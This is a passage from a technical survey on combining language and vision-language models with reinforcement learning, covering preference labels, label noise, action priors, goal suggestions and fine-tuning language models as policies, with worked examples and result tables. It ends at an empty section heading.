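Many robot tasks have no text messages, and some are hard to describe in words. Describing a half-folded cloth, for example, would require specifying where each part lies. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) instead used a vision-language model to compare pairs of images against a one-sentence goal. The model first described how well each image met the goal, then used this description to choose a preference label. On three of four tasks, this two-step prompt led to higher success than asking for a label directly.

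Labelling continues throughout training here too. The agent practises, the program draws pairs of stored images, the model labels them, and the reward network learns from the new labels. The program then recalculates the reward for all stored experience. Unlike Motif, it discards pairs for which the model has no preference.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated tasks, including balancing a pole, opening a drawer, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water without spilling. It beat rewards based on embedding similarity and on direct scores in all seven. On six, it did at least as well as a reward fitted to error-free labels computed from the benchmark's own reward function. Direct scoring failed on the drawer task because the model gave most images a score of 0, so the reward network learned to predict 0 everywhere.

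To help the model, the researchers made the robot arm invisible in the images for three of the tasks, which is easy in a simulator but requires image editing in the real world. They also switched from Gemini-Pro to GPT-4V for folding cloth, where Gemini-Pro did poorly. Even so, cloth folding was the only task where the method's labels contained errors.

Wang and colleagues checked the labels against each task's true progress. The model was right more often than wrong on every task, and it was generally more accurate when the two images differed more in progress. It could tell an open drawer from a closed one more reliably than it could tell a drawer open by 10 centimetres from one open by 11. The lower accuracy on similar images could become a problem late in training, when most of the agent's recent images show similar, nearly successful states.

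### Random errors and consistent ones

The effect of wrong labels depends on whether the errors are random. Suppose event A should score 1 higher than event B, so that an accurate labeller prefers A 73% of the time. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, A wins only 64% of comparisons, and the fitted difference shrinks from 1 to about 0.57. A still scores higher than B, and more labels make the estimate more precise. But if the model consistently prefers B because B's description is longer, the reward network learns the wrong order, and more labels from the same model don't correct it.

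Motif's labels had a bias of this second kind, towards longer messages. The vision-language model that Müller and Kudenko used usually picked the second image in a pair, whatever the order. Showing each pair in both orders exposes that bias because the two labels contradict each other, but no similar check reveals a preference for longer messages.

Recent work on reward models for chatbots also treats errors as uneven. *CleanRM* (2026) notes that standard methods for cleaning labels generally assume one error rate for all the data, although people label clear cases consistently and disagree about ambiguous ones. It corrects for this with a small set of trusted labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) ran an automatic error detector on UltraFeedback, a chat dataset labelled by a language model, and flagged 5,957 of 97,816 pairs, or about 6%. The detector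 can miss errors and flag correct labels, and error rates for chat may not carry over to games or robots. The paper also warns that training a policy amplifies errors in the reward. This applies to any agent, because reinforcement learning trains it towards whatever behaviour the reward overrates.

A reward model's confident errors do the most damage. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that reward models were wrong by a large margin much less often when the labels recorded how strongly the rater preferred one option. A designer could ask a language model for the same information ("slightly better" or "much better") at almost no extra cost, though nobody appears to have tested this on game or robot agents.

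Raters can disagree without any of them being wrong. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined chat data labelled by people and traced most disagreements to vague tasks or different tastes in style. In NetHack, one rater might prefer finding a staircase and another killing a monster, because "progress" could mean either. Averaging their labels would hide that the designer has not decided which one it means. In the text-labelling project described in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), six language models label the same passages, and experts revise the instructions where the models differ most.

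### Paying for better labels only where they matter

For robots, several methods combine model-generated labels with a few better ones. *TREND* (2025) reports that using all of a vision-language model's labels directly can lead to poor policies, and adds a few expert demonstrations to help remove errors from them. *Preference VLM* (2025) concludes that embedding models need fine-tuning on human feedback because their scores only roughly track an expert's progress.

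*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the sorting step in most detail. An embedding model labels every pair, and the current reward network assigns each label a probability. The program keeps plausible labels and reverses those with a probability below 1 in 1,000. Pairs in between are uncertain, and the program sends some of them to a slower, more accurate judge, which can be a person or a large vision-language model. In each round of 128 pairs, at most 32 go to this judge. Its answers train the reward network and improve the embedding model.

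On most of eight robot tasks, this method used half as many of the judge's labels and matched a standard method that sends every pair to the judge. On the drawer-opening task, it needed 80% fewer labels. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, it did as well with 10,000 queries as RL-VLM-F did with 20,000 on the tasks compared. At about 5 seconds per query, that cuts the labelling time from 28 hours to 14 if the queries run one after another.

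The reversal rule favors the reward network's prediction over the label, so it could reverse correct labels if the network has learned a consistent bias. The experiments don't address this risk. Choosing pairs for the judge at random did somewhat worse than choosing uncertain ones, but it would have a better chance of exposing errors the network makes with high confidence.

Ghosh and colleagues also found that the labels went out of date. The embedding model had learned from comparisons of early, clumsy behaviour, and success first rose and then fell as the agent moved beyond that behaviour. Training the embedding model to predict which action links two successive images kept performance stable, apparently because it then learned how the environment works as well as what early attempts looked like.

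### An order of work

Looking for these problems takes the least effort before training, starting with the data. The designer should list the captions by frequency and check for the events a finished agent should reach. If an event is missing, adding labels to the same data won't help. The designer can instead record better play, write some examples by hand, or label during training as ONI does. Common captions should stay common in the sample, since ONI's ranking variant failed without them.

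The next step is to audit the labels. A person labels a few hundred pairs without seeing the model's answers, and the model labels the same pairs in both orders. With 200 pairs and a true error rate of 20%, the measured rate will usually fall within about 5.5 percentage points of the truth, which is precise enough to tell a usable labeller from a poor one. Errors on close pairs should be counted separately, because the model can do poorly on them even when its overall error rate is low. If two people often disagree, the designer should first make the goal in the prompt more specific. If the people agree with each other and the model repeatedly makes the same mistake, the designer should give it a hint, provide a better caption or replace the model.

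The designer then fits the reward network and reads the 50 or so captions with the highest scores, because the agent will try hardest to produce those. It helps to check whether the agent could trigger each one at will without making progress. "It's a wall" ranked high in Motif's list, and an agent can produce it by walking into a wall. The count limits how much reward the agent can earn this way in one episode, and without it the same error could ruin the agent.

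The last step is training, which starts with a short run and two controls. One control uses only the task reward, and the other gives every caption the same score. If the same-score control does as well as the learned reward, the model's preferences are adding nothing. During the run, the designer should log which captions earn the most reward and how many of those the model has never judged. When that number rises, the model should label more captions.

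## Using the model to suggest actions and goals

A language model can suggest single actions or goals to an agent. The agent still learns from its own experience, so the harm from a bad suggestion depends on how strictly the method makes the agent follow it.

### Action priors

An action prior is a probability distribution over actions that a language model supplies before the agent has learned from experience. Suppose the agent in the key-and-door puzzle is holding the key in front of the locked door. The language model gives a probability of 0.7 to moving forward, 0.2 to toggling and 0.1 to dropping the key, and the agent's own Q-values, Q(a), for these actions are 0, 0.5 and 0.

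One way to combine the two is to choose the policy π that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \beta \sum_a \pi(a) \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)}$$

where p is the prior. The first sum is the expected value. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when π equals p and grows as they move apart. The number β sets the price of departing from the prior.

To find the best policy, write Q(a) as β ln e^(Q(a)/β) and move it into the logarithm. Then define

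$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{p(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_a p(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\beta}$$

and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta \sum_a \pi(a) \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi^*(a)}$$

The policy has no effect on β ln Z. The remaining sum is the divergence of π from π\*, which is never negative and is 0 only when the two are equal. The best policy is therefore π\*, or

$$\pi(a) \propto p(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\beta}$$

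This is the formula given earlier for a language model trained on learned scores, with Q-values in place of the scores. In the example, it gives these probabilities:

| Action | Prior | Value | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move forward | 0.7 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| Toggle | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| Drop the key | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.003 |

At β = 1 the agent mostly follows the language model and walks into the door, but at β = 0.1 its own experience dominates. Moving forward and dropping the key have the same value, so the agent is seven times as likely to move forward as to drop the key at any β.

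If the prior for toggling were 0, the product would be 0 however high the value, so the agent would never toggle, whatever it learned from experience. A very small prior is nearly as bad. At 0.001, toggling would have to be worth β ln 700, or about 6.6β, more than moving forward just to become equally likely. With β = 1, that is more than the puzzle's largest possible reward. Designers can avoid this by mixing in a little uniform probability. Taking 97% of the prior and adding 0.01 for each of the three actions guarantees that none falls below 0.01.

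Passing on the model's whole distribution can also work better than passing on only its first choice. *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025) compares the two in autonomous cyber operations, where agents had guidance for 64 episodes and then learned alone. After the guidance ended, the agent given a distribution earned an average reward of about 68, compared with about 59 for the agent given a single recommended action. In the example above, a single recommendation would always be "move forward", while a distribution would lead the agent to toggle one time in five.

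### Usefulness and feasibility in a robot kitchen

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) presented SayCan, an early system that uses a language model to help choose a robot's actions. A one-armed robot carries out requests such as "I spilled my drink, can you help?" using a fixed list of skills, each with a short description. The language model PaLM gives each description a probability as the next step of the plan. A value function, trained by reinforcement learning, estimates the chance that the robot can complete each skill from its current state. The program multiplies the two numbers, runs the skill with the highest product, adds it to the plan and repeats the process.

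Suppose PaLM assigns 0.5 to "pick up the sponge" and 0.3 to "find a sponge", but no sponge is in view, so their chances of success are 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.05 and 0.27, and the robot looks for a sponge first. The product has the form of the action-prior formula, with the logarithm of the success probability in place of Q(a)/β, but the robot always takes the top-scoring skill instead of sampling.

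Human raters judged SayCan on 101 requests. In a mock kitchen, it chose a correct plan for 84% of them and carried out 74% successfully. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the value functions, correct plans in the mock kitchen fell to 67%. The drop was largest on requests that depended on the robot's current situation, from 64% to 18%. Ahn and colleagues write that this kind of grounding nearly doubled performance, but their overall planning results show a smaller improvement, with errors halving from 33% to 16%.

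The value function estimates whether a skill will succeed, but only the language model scores whether it will help, so the robot can successfully carry out a useless step. Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of the errors to the language model, which often ended long plans too early and handled negation poorly, as in "a snack that isn't an apple". Prompting the model to write an explanation before choosing a skill helped with negation.

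### Choosing among equally good conventions

Action priors can also help agents choose among strategies that the task reward doesn't distinguish. In many cooperative games, several ways of playing earn the same score, but partners who follow different conventions fail. Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, used a written instruction to choose the convention.

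Hu and Sadigh began with a small game in which Alice sees five balls, each worth 1 or −1, and Bob is blindfolded. Alice says a number from 1 to 5, and Bob either picks up a ball or ends the game. Once Bob has picked up a ball, it is worth −1. Ordinary Q-learning often settles on an arbitrary code, in which "3" might mean ball 5, because such a code scores as well as the obvious one. Hu and Sadigh gave a language model the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner" and used its predictions as Bob's prior. In all ten runs, Bob learned to pick the ball that Alice named. The language model could not predict when Bob should stop, but the agents learned from the reward that a repeated number means there is nothing left to collect.

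The larger experiment used Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They give hints about colour or rank and try to play cards in order, for at most 25 points. Experienced players often agree that a colour hint means "play this card" and a rank hint means "keep it", or the reverse. GPT-3.5 received one of these conventions and the partner's last move, then answered yes or no for each possible action. The agent, called instructQ, chose the action with the highest

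$$Q(a) + \lambda \ln p(a)$$

which is also the most probable action under the formula above when β = λ. With the scaling that Hu and Sadigh used, a "yes" is worth exactly λ more than a "no". They started λ at 0.15 and halved it four times, to about 0.009. A successfully played card is worth 1 point, so the instruction could decide between near-equal moves but was too weak to justify wasting a card. When the agents played with copies of themselves, they scored 23.8 to 23.9, against 24.0 for ordinary Q-learning.

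Ten people then played one game with each of three partners, in random order:

| Partner | Average score | Games lost by running out of lives |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 9.8 | 5 of 10 |
| InstructQ, instruction hidden | 7.8 | 6 of 10 |
| InstructQ, instruction shown | 18.7 | 1 of 10 |

The standard errors are 2 to 3 points, so the results show no clear difference between the ordinary agent and the instructed one when people did not know the instruction. Training with an instruction helped only the people who had read it. They also rated how well the agent followed it at 6.0 out of 7 on average, which is direct evidence that the agent's behaviour matched a stated intention. However, nobody received a description of the ordinary agent's habits, so the experiment doesn't show whether people benefited from the instructed convention itself or from knowing their partner's convention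 at all. The ordinary agent mixed both kinds of hint, so its habits would have been harder to describe.

The prior had to be present during training. When Hu and Sadigh added it to an already trained agent, the agent's score with copies of itself fell, and its score with instructed partners rose by less than 0.2 points.

### A fixed prior inside standard algorithms

Yan, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, reach the same formula through Bayes' rule. The language model supplies the prior probability that an action is sensible, and e^(Q(a)/β) is the evidence from experience. They applied it to text games with an unchanged language model, usually Qwen-1.5 with 7 billion parameters.

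They gave the language model the current situation and the list of legal actions, sampled five answers, and matched each to a legal action with simple rules. Because it samples answers, the method doesn't need the model's internal probabilities. The agent then chose among the five candidates according to their Q-values. When it updated its Q-value estimates, it considered only the actions the language model had suggested for the next state.

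This matches the formula only as the number of samples grows without limit. With five samples, an action whose prior is 0.2 has a 0.8⁵, or 33%, chance of being missing from the candidates. The agent can therefore choose it at most 67% of the time, whatever its value, while the formula gives 97% in the puzzle example at β = 0.1. The agent cannot choose an action that the model never suggests.

The short list still helped in ALFWorld, a set of household text games with up to 50 legal actions and a reward only at the end. DQN, a standard algorithm that learns Q-values with a neural network, made little progress, while DQN with the prior learned to solve many of the tasks. The agent with the prior also succeeded in a cooking game and on a slippery grid called Frozen Lake, even though the language model could not solve either task by naming one action per state. Yan and colleagues also added the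 prior to PPO as a KL penalty, which worked similarly well.

Their headline result is a reduction of over 90% in the data needed for offline learning, where the agent learns from recorded play. It comes from making a salad in the cooking game. With 1,000 recorded steps, conservative Q-learning (CQL), a standard offline method, scored 0.32, meaning it chopped the vegetables but did not deliver the dish. With the prior, it scored 1.01. CQL alone still scored 0.32 with 12,000 steps, but reached 1.33 with 24,000, slightly above the 1.31 scored with the prior. On this task, the prior reduced the data needed but did not raise the final score.

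The learned Q-values also improved the model's choices on new tasks. On ALFWorld tasks not seen in training, Qwen 7B succeeded 4% of the time alone and 46% of the time when the Q-values chose among five of its suggestions. Replacing it with a 32-billion-parameter model raised these figures to 33% and 63%, with no further training of the Q-values. On familiar tasks, 15 suggestions usually led to worse results than 10, perhaps because the longer lists included actions that the Q-values had not covered in training.

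### Suggesting goals

An agent given a goal must still work out the individual actions, so goals suit environments where the language model can suggest what is worth doing but not which controls to use. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) introduced ELLM, which turns suggested goals into rewards. The language model is given a description of the agent's situation and proposes sensible goals. After each action, a caption describes what the agent did, and a sentence encoder compares the caption with the goals. If the similarity to a goal passes a threshold, the agent receives a reward, but only once per goal in each episode.

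Embedding similarity did poorly when Klissarov and colleagues compared observations with a description of the overall task. ELLM instead compares events with goals of similar scope. For example, the goal "collect wood" closely resembles a caption about collecting wood.

Du and colleagues tested ELLM in Crafter and in Housekeep, a household simulator in which a robot puts misplaced objects where they belong. The agents first practised without a task reward. ELLM's agents covered more of the sensible behaviours than the baseline agents did, and usually did as well or better on later tasks. Rewards for novelty are less selective, because most new situations in a large environment have nothing to do with any useful task.

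How well ELLM works depends on the quality of both the suggested goals and the captions. If the model suggests making an iron pickaxe to a Crafter agent that has no table, furnace or iron, no event will match the goal and the agent will earn no reward for it. If all the goals are like this, the agent gets no more reward than it did without the suggestions. Feasible but useless goals do more harm, because the agent will learn to reach them. With poor captions, the agent can miss a reward for a success or receive one for the wrong event. For example, if the captions describe both eating a plant and collecting a sapling as "interacting with a plant", the agent can earn the reward for eating by collecting a sapling.

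The goals act as an added reward, so keeping them during training on the task can change the best policy. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by using stored goals as potentials.

### Hints that the agent can ignore

Jain and Grossmann (2025), in *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, added a language model's advice to the agent's observation and left the reward and training algorithm unchanged. Every five steps, they gave Llama 3 70B a text map of the room, the last five actions and the task, and it generated a recommended action. The observation included this recommendation and a flag marking whether a hint was present, so the agent could learn through PPO how much to rely on the hints.

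In a random sample of 30 hints, 73% matched the best action. The researchers tested them on three tasks from BabyAI, a set of instruction-following tasks built on MiniGrid:

| Task | No hints | Model's hints | Hints from a perfect planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Open a particular door | 74.2% | 75.0% | 96.4% |
| Pick up an object described by its location | 17.2% | 29.5% | 42.1% |

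On the easiest task, agents with hints reached 50% success after 120,000 frames instead of 1.08 million. Jain and Grossmann conclude that hints help more as tasks get harder. The door task fits this conclusion poorly, since perfect hints raised success by 22 points but the model's hints raised it by less than 1. Hint quality seems to matter at least as much as task difficulty.

Hints may also have helped on the hardest task by telling the agent which object to fetch, since the language model received the written instruction and the agents in the table did not. When all the agents received the instruction, hints raised success from 15.9% to 20.4%, a much smaller gain.

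Goals did not work as hints. On the easiest task, even perfect subgoals brought no improvement, probably because "go next to the object" only repeats what the agent already has to do. Hints also require many queries. A run of 5 million frames with one hint every five steps needs a million, and an agent that has learned to rely on hints may still need them after training.

### Guidance from a model's internal representations

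Text hints and named actions don't suit a robot whose actions are lists of numbers. In *LaGO*, Liu, Huang and Wu (2026) therefore attached new input and output layers to Llama 2 7B. The input layers convert the robot's measurements into the model's internal representation, and the output layer predicts the next action. They trained this system on expert demonstrations, froze it and used it as a prior for a small PPO agent.

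Average success rose from 15.1% to 27.2% on CLEVR-Robot, where the agent pushes balls into position, and from 2.7% to 15.2% on MetaWorld's robot-arm tasks. The gains were usually largest on tasks that the demonstrations covered. On MetaWorld's unfamiliar tasks, success rose only from 5.7% to 8.2% in the easier set and from 0.5% to 5.8% in the harder one.

These figures don't show how much of the gain came from language-model knowledge, because ordinary PPO had no access to the demonstrations. A fairer baseline would be a network trained on the same data but without language pretraining. When Liu and colleagues replaced Llama 2 with the smaller TinyLlama, the guidance got worse, so the choice of model matters. They also report that the prior controlled the robot better on its own than the PPO agent did with the prior's help. The main benefit of the second stage may therefore be a smaller policy,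 since the PPO policy has about 57,000 parameters and the prior has billions.

### A memory of suggestions

*MIRA* (Nourzad and Joe-Wong, 2026) queries the language model less often by storing its advice. Before training, the language model divides the task into subgoals and suggests short sequences of actions for them. MIRA keeps these in a graph that links each sequence to its subgoal and each subgoal to the final goal. During training, it adds the agent's own successful sequences and removes those that have gone unused for a set number of episodes. It queries the language model again only when the graph has offered no useful guidance for several episodes in a row.

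The advice enters through the advantage A, PPO's estimate of how much better an action was than the average action in that state. MIRA replaces it with

$$\tilde{A} = \eta A + \xi U$$

where U measures how closely the agent's action and position match a stored sequence. U also takes account of the sequence's estimated reward, its confidence score and its relevance to the current goal. Over the course of training, η rises to 1 and ξ falls to 0.

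Suppose A is 0.01 early in training, because the agent has hardly ever seen a reward, and U is 0.5. With η = 0.8 and ξ = 0.4, the adjusted advantage is 0.208, enough to make PPO favour the action. Later, the agent may learn from experience that the action is poor, with A = −0.2. With η = 1 and ξ = 0.01, the adjusted advantage is then −0.195, so the suggestion has little effect.

In the key-and-door puzzle and in a task with two doors to open in order, MIRA's success rate was about twice that of a hierarchical method that used policies pretrained with a language model. On Frozen Lake, MIRA learned faster than PPO, but PPO eventually caught up. In a key-and-door room with distracting objects, LLM4Teach learned faster at first, but MIRA matched its final performance with about 30 queries per run, compared with more than 500 for LLM4Teach. These results are averages over four runs. MIRA chooses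 stored sequences by room layout and compares positions on the grid, so it probably works best when the same layouts recur.

### Recovering from wrong advice

| Method | What limits bad advice | Result with poor advice |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan | Low feasibility; the system does not learn from a bad plan | 65% of errors came from the language model |
| InstructQ | Task reward, with a shrinking weight on the prior | No noticeable loss with 10–15% of answers flipped |
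| Yan and colleagues' prior | Q-values, but only among suggested actions | A 4B model's suggestions cut success on familiar tasks from 80% to 27% |
| ELLM | Unreachable goals earn nothing | Reachable but useless goals still earn rewards |
| Hints in the observation | PPO can learn to ignore them | Not tested with deliberately wrong hints |
| LaGO | Task reward, against a constant pull | A TinyLlama prior sometimes did worse than plain PPO |
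| MIRA | Screening, replacement and a fading weight | Small drop when advice worsened late; poor results with a weak model from the start |

Hu and Sadigh ran the most systematic test, flipping a growing share of GPT-3.5's answers at random. They also tried a shorter instruction, which led to mistakes on about 3% of the questions. Nearly all of these mistakes came after a hint about rank, yet the resulting agents played almost identically to the originals. A few consistent errors therefore did no harm in Hanabi, but the experiment does not show whether a 10% error rate would be safe if all the errors concerned the same situation.

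LaGO is more exposed because its weight on the prior never falls. In tasks with discrete actions, its training objective adds β ln π(a), where a is the prior's preferred action. Suppose that action is worth 0 and the best alternative is worth 0.5. An agent that chooses the prior's action with probability x gets

$$0.5\,(1 - x) + \beta \ln x$$

which is highest at x = 2β. At β = 0.1, the agent keeps making the wrong choice 20% of the time, however long it trains. If the better action were worth only 0.05 more, the agent would never switch to it. Unlike the KL penalty, this term doesn't rule out actions that the prior ignores, but the pull towards the preferred one is permanent. Liu and colleagues themselves suggest reducing the weight as the agent improves.

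Early advice can have lasting effects even as its weight fades, because it determines what the agent experiences. Nourzad and Joe-Wong switched to a different model and turned off screening late in training, when the advice had little influence. MIRA remained stable, but it converged more slowly and its final return was slightly lower. Changing the model from the start made a much bigger difference. Gemma 3 recommended checking the door after every pickup, which wasted steps, and the agent performed poorly. Claude Sonnet 4's advice led to slow progress and a plateau before the agent recovered.

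Screening can remove some bad advice before the agent sees it. MIRA discards a suggestion if the language model gives it a low probability or if repeated samples disagree. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models* (Shoaeinaeini and Harrison, 2024) instead gives uncertain advice less weight. It runs the language model several times with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the answers vary. In MiniGrid, this worked better than either uncalibrated advice or no advice.

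Neither check catches the model's confident errors. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents in ALFWorld that repeat an invalid action with high confidence until they run out of steps. A prior that kept recommending such an action would pass a confidence test every time, and only feedback from the environment could reveal the error.

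Before relying on any of these methods, a designer can train one agent with suggestions shuffled between situations. The shuffled suggestions have the same form and frequency as the real ones but no longer match the agent's situation. If this agent learns as fast as one given the real suggestions, the language model's knowledge did not cause the gain. If it does much worse than an agent given no suggestions, the weight on the suggestions is too high or falls too slowly. The shuffling should begin with the first episode, when the agent has no experience to weigh against the suggestions.

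## Fine-tuning the language model to act

A fixed language model can keep making the same bad suggestion even when the agent's experience repeatedly contradicts it. Fine-tuning avoids this by making the language model itself the policy, so training on rewards can correct its mistakes.

### Turning text probabilities into a policy

At each step, a program writes the goal, the current situation and the permitted actions into a prompt. It then scores each action by the probability that the model gives to the action's name as the next piece of text. A name usually consists of several tokens, so its score is a product:

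$$P(a \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(w_i \mid s, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

where s is the prompt and w₁ to w_N are the tokens of action a. Suppose the agent is holding the key in front of the locked door, and the scores are 0.06 for "go forward", 0.03 for "toggle" and 0.01 for "drop". The remaining 0.90 belongs to text that isn't a permitted action. The program rescales the three scores to 60%, 30% and 10%, then samples an action. The agent can never choose an illegal action this way, but the model has to process every permitted action at every step.

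PPO also needs an estimate of the state's value, which a small extra network computes from the language model's internal representation of the prompt. If toggling turns out better than expected, PPO adjusts the weights to make "toggle" more probable after that prompt. The same weights determine the model's output for every other prompt, so the change may help in similar situations or damage unrelated knowledge.

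### Why long action names score lower

Every token has a probability below 1, so each extra token in an action's name lowers the product of the token probabilities. Suppose the model gives each word a probability of 0.5. "Serve the dish" then scores 0.125 and "pick up the tomato" scores 0.0625, so the agent is twice as likely to serve the dish only because its name is shorter.

*True Knowledge Comes from Practice* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this in a system called TWOSOME, which divides the logarithm of each score by the number of words in the action's name before rescaling. Both actions in the example then score 0.5.

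They also tried dividing the log probability by the number of tokens, which overcorrects when a word has more than one. LLaMA-7B, the model they used, splits "chop" into "ch" and "op". Once "ch" has appeared, "op" is almost certain. If "ch" has a probability of 0.1 and "op" 0.95, the whole word has a probability of 0.095. Dividing the log probability by two raises the score to 0.31, about three times that of an equally plausible word that the model doesn't split.

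Dividing by length also flattens the policy. If one three-word action is 125 times as probable as another, it is only five times as probable after the correction. Some flattening can help the agent explore, but too much loses the model's knowledge. Agents with word normalisation learned the best policy on all four cooking and household tasks. Agents without normalisation learned quickly on three of the tasks but then suddenly got much worse, and token normalisation slowed learning on the cooking tasks.

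### GLAM and the value of pretrained weights

In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) tested how much the model's earlier training contributes. Their method, GLAM, scores actions as described above, and all its action names have similar lengths. They built BabyAI-Text, a version of BabyAI that describes the room in phrases such as "yellow box 2 steps left and 1 step forward". The agent has six commands and must work among eight irrelevant objects. Its tasks are to go to an object, pick one up, put one next to another, do two things in order or unlock a door.

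The researchers fine-tuned a 780-million-parameter FLAN-T5 model in four runs of 1.5 million steps each. The average success rate across runs reached 80% after 250,000 steps and 90% after about 600,000. A network with the same design but almost no pretrained weights was still below 20% at the end. A PPO agent that received the grid as symbols almost reached 40%.

The untrained network also differed in having a new output layer, with one output per action. Carta and colleagues separately tested the effect of this layer on the "go to" task. A pretrained model with a new output layer took about 250,000 steps to overtake the untrained networks, and then improved suddenly. Much of the early advantage therefore depended on keeping the original output layer, which connects the model's knowledge to words.

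The averages also overstate the agent's ability somewhat, because easy tasks finish sooner and so are counted more often. After training, the agent had mastered going to objects and picking them up, but it could not reliably unlock doors. To do so, it had to find a key of the right colour and discover that "toggle" opens the door. Carta and colleagues report that it never learned to associate the task with the key. The language model may well have been trained on text about keys and locked doors, but this did not give the agent a working plan for unlocking one.

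Wrong knowledge did little lasting harm. When the researchers swapped the effects of "turn left" and "turn right", the agent started badly but converged at a similar speed. Adding useless commands such as "sleep" and "think" did not slow it down either.

The researchers then changed the words and tasks without further training:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar nouns, such as "tree" | No loss |
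| Invented names, such as "faze dax" | Success 13% lower |
| Pick up one object, then another | 12% success, against 7% before fine-tuning and 5% for random actions |
| Synonyms for the commands, such as "move ahead" | 12% success, against 1% before fine-tuning |
| Everything in French, on the "go to" task only | 2% success, against 30% for random actions |

The agent's success with invented names shows that it had learned to use directions and distances. It doesn't show that knowledge about objects helped, since the agent can match "faze dax" in the goal with "faze dax" in the description without knowing what either word means. In the synonym test, the agent has to match different words by their meaning, and it failed in most episodes.

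Carta and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with behaviour cloning, which trains a model to imitate recorded actions. They trained one agent on 400,000 recorded steps from a program that always succeeds. It succeeded in 73% of "go to" episodes, compared with 82% for an agent trained by reinforcement learning for the same number of steps. With invented names, the figures were 63% and 74%. One likely reason for the gap is that flawless recordings contain no examples of how to recover from mistakes.

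### Household tasks and unseen instructions

TWOSOME works with larger actions, such as "walk to the living room", so the model's everyday knowledge is more useful. In Overcooked, a cooking game, the agent makes two kinds of salad. In VirtualHome, a simulated house, it either heats a pancake or sits down to watch television with milk and chips. In the television task, an agent carrying both the milk and the chips has no free hand to switch on the set.

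TWOSOME learned the best policy for the first salad in 10,000 steps and for the second in 80,000. PPO trained from scratch settled on worse policies and needed more than 500,000 steps to converge when learning the second salad. In VirtualHome, PPO learned nothing until the researchers removed irrelevant actions, after which it solved the pancake task but not the television task. LLaMA without fine-tuning never made the second salad and completed the other tasks only occasionally.

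Some of TWOSOME's advantage came from the prompt. Tan and colleagues recommend naming the relevant objects in the description, because language models give higher probability to words that have already appeared. Stating that the task is to make a tomato salad raises the probability of tomato-related actions even when no tomato is in view. The main comparison also lacks a network of the same design with untrained weights, so it can't separate the effects of pretraining and the prompt as cleanly as GLAM does.

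Its transfer tests are more informative. After training on the pancake task, the agent performed perfectly with cheese, a hamburger, an apple pie or a pizza in place of the pancake. It also completed the television task in 97% of 100 episodes, although the model could barely do so before fine-tuning. Heating a pancake doesn't teach an agent to put down the milk before switching on a television, so training probably taught the model how to act in this simulator, and its earlier knowledge supplied much of the new sequence.

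TWOSOME is sample-efficient, but Tan and colleagues write that fine-tuning a language model takes far more time and compute than training a PPO agent from scratch, partly because the language model has to score every valid action at every step.

*Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks* (Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2023) tested generalisation on a larger scale with a system called LLaRP. LLaRP leaves the weights of LLaMA-7B unchanged and trains new parts around it. One part converts camera images into the model's internal representation. Another converts the model's output into probabilities for 70 robot skills, such as picking up an apple, so LLaRP doesn't score action names.

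The robot trained on 150,000 household instructions, with rewards only for completing a task or part of one. The researchers then gave it 1,000 new instructions in unfamiliar houses. Some used new wording for familiar behaviour, such as "the round red fruit" for an apple. Others required new behaviour, such as finding all the apples or checking whether the fridge is open before deciding where to put an apple.

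| Agent | All new instructions | Familiar behaviour, new wording | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaRP | 42% | 38% | 45% |
| Smaller policy with Flan-T5 reading the instruction | 25% | 23% | 28% |
| ChatGPT, no training on the tasks | 22% | 21% | 23% |
| LLaRP's design, trained from scratch | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| LLaMA-65B, no training on the tasks | 12% | 10% | 14% |

The last two rows roughly separate the effect of stored knowledge from the effect of training on the task. With only one of these, the success rate was below 20%, while LLaRP, which had both, reached 42%. The comparison isn't exact, because the network trained from scratch had 2 billion parameters instead of LLaRP's 7 billion, and LLaMA-65B planned without camera images. But images alone would not have been enough, since an untuned vision-language model with 80 billion parameters succeeded only 6% of the time.

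LLaRP almost always followed its training instructions successfully in new houses, so the drop to 42% came from the new instructions. Every agent did poorly when asked to move three objects after training with at most two. With further training on those three-object instructions, LLaRP became nearly perfect after 500,000 steps, a third as many as the Flan-T5 agent needed.

Factual knowledge may not explain all of the benefit. Szot and colleagues also trained LLaRP on 55 Atari games, and in 43 of them it did better than the version trained from scratch. Knowing where people keep household objects doesn't help in these games, so pretraining probably also gives the network a general ability to process sequences.

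### Does writing out the reasoning help?

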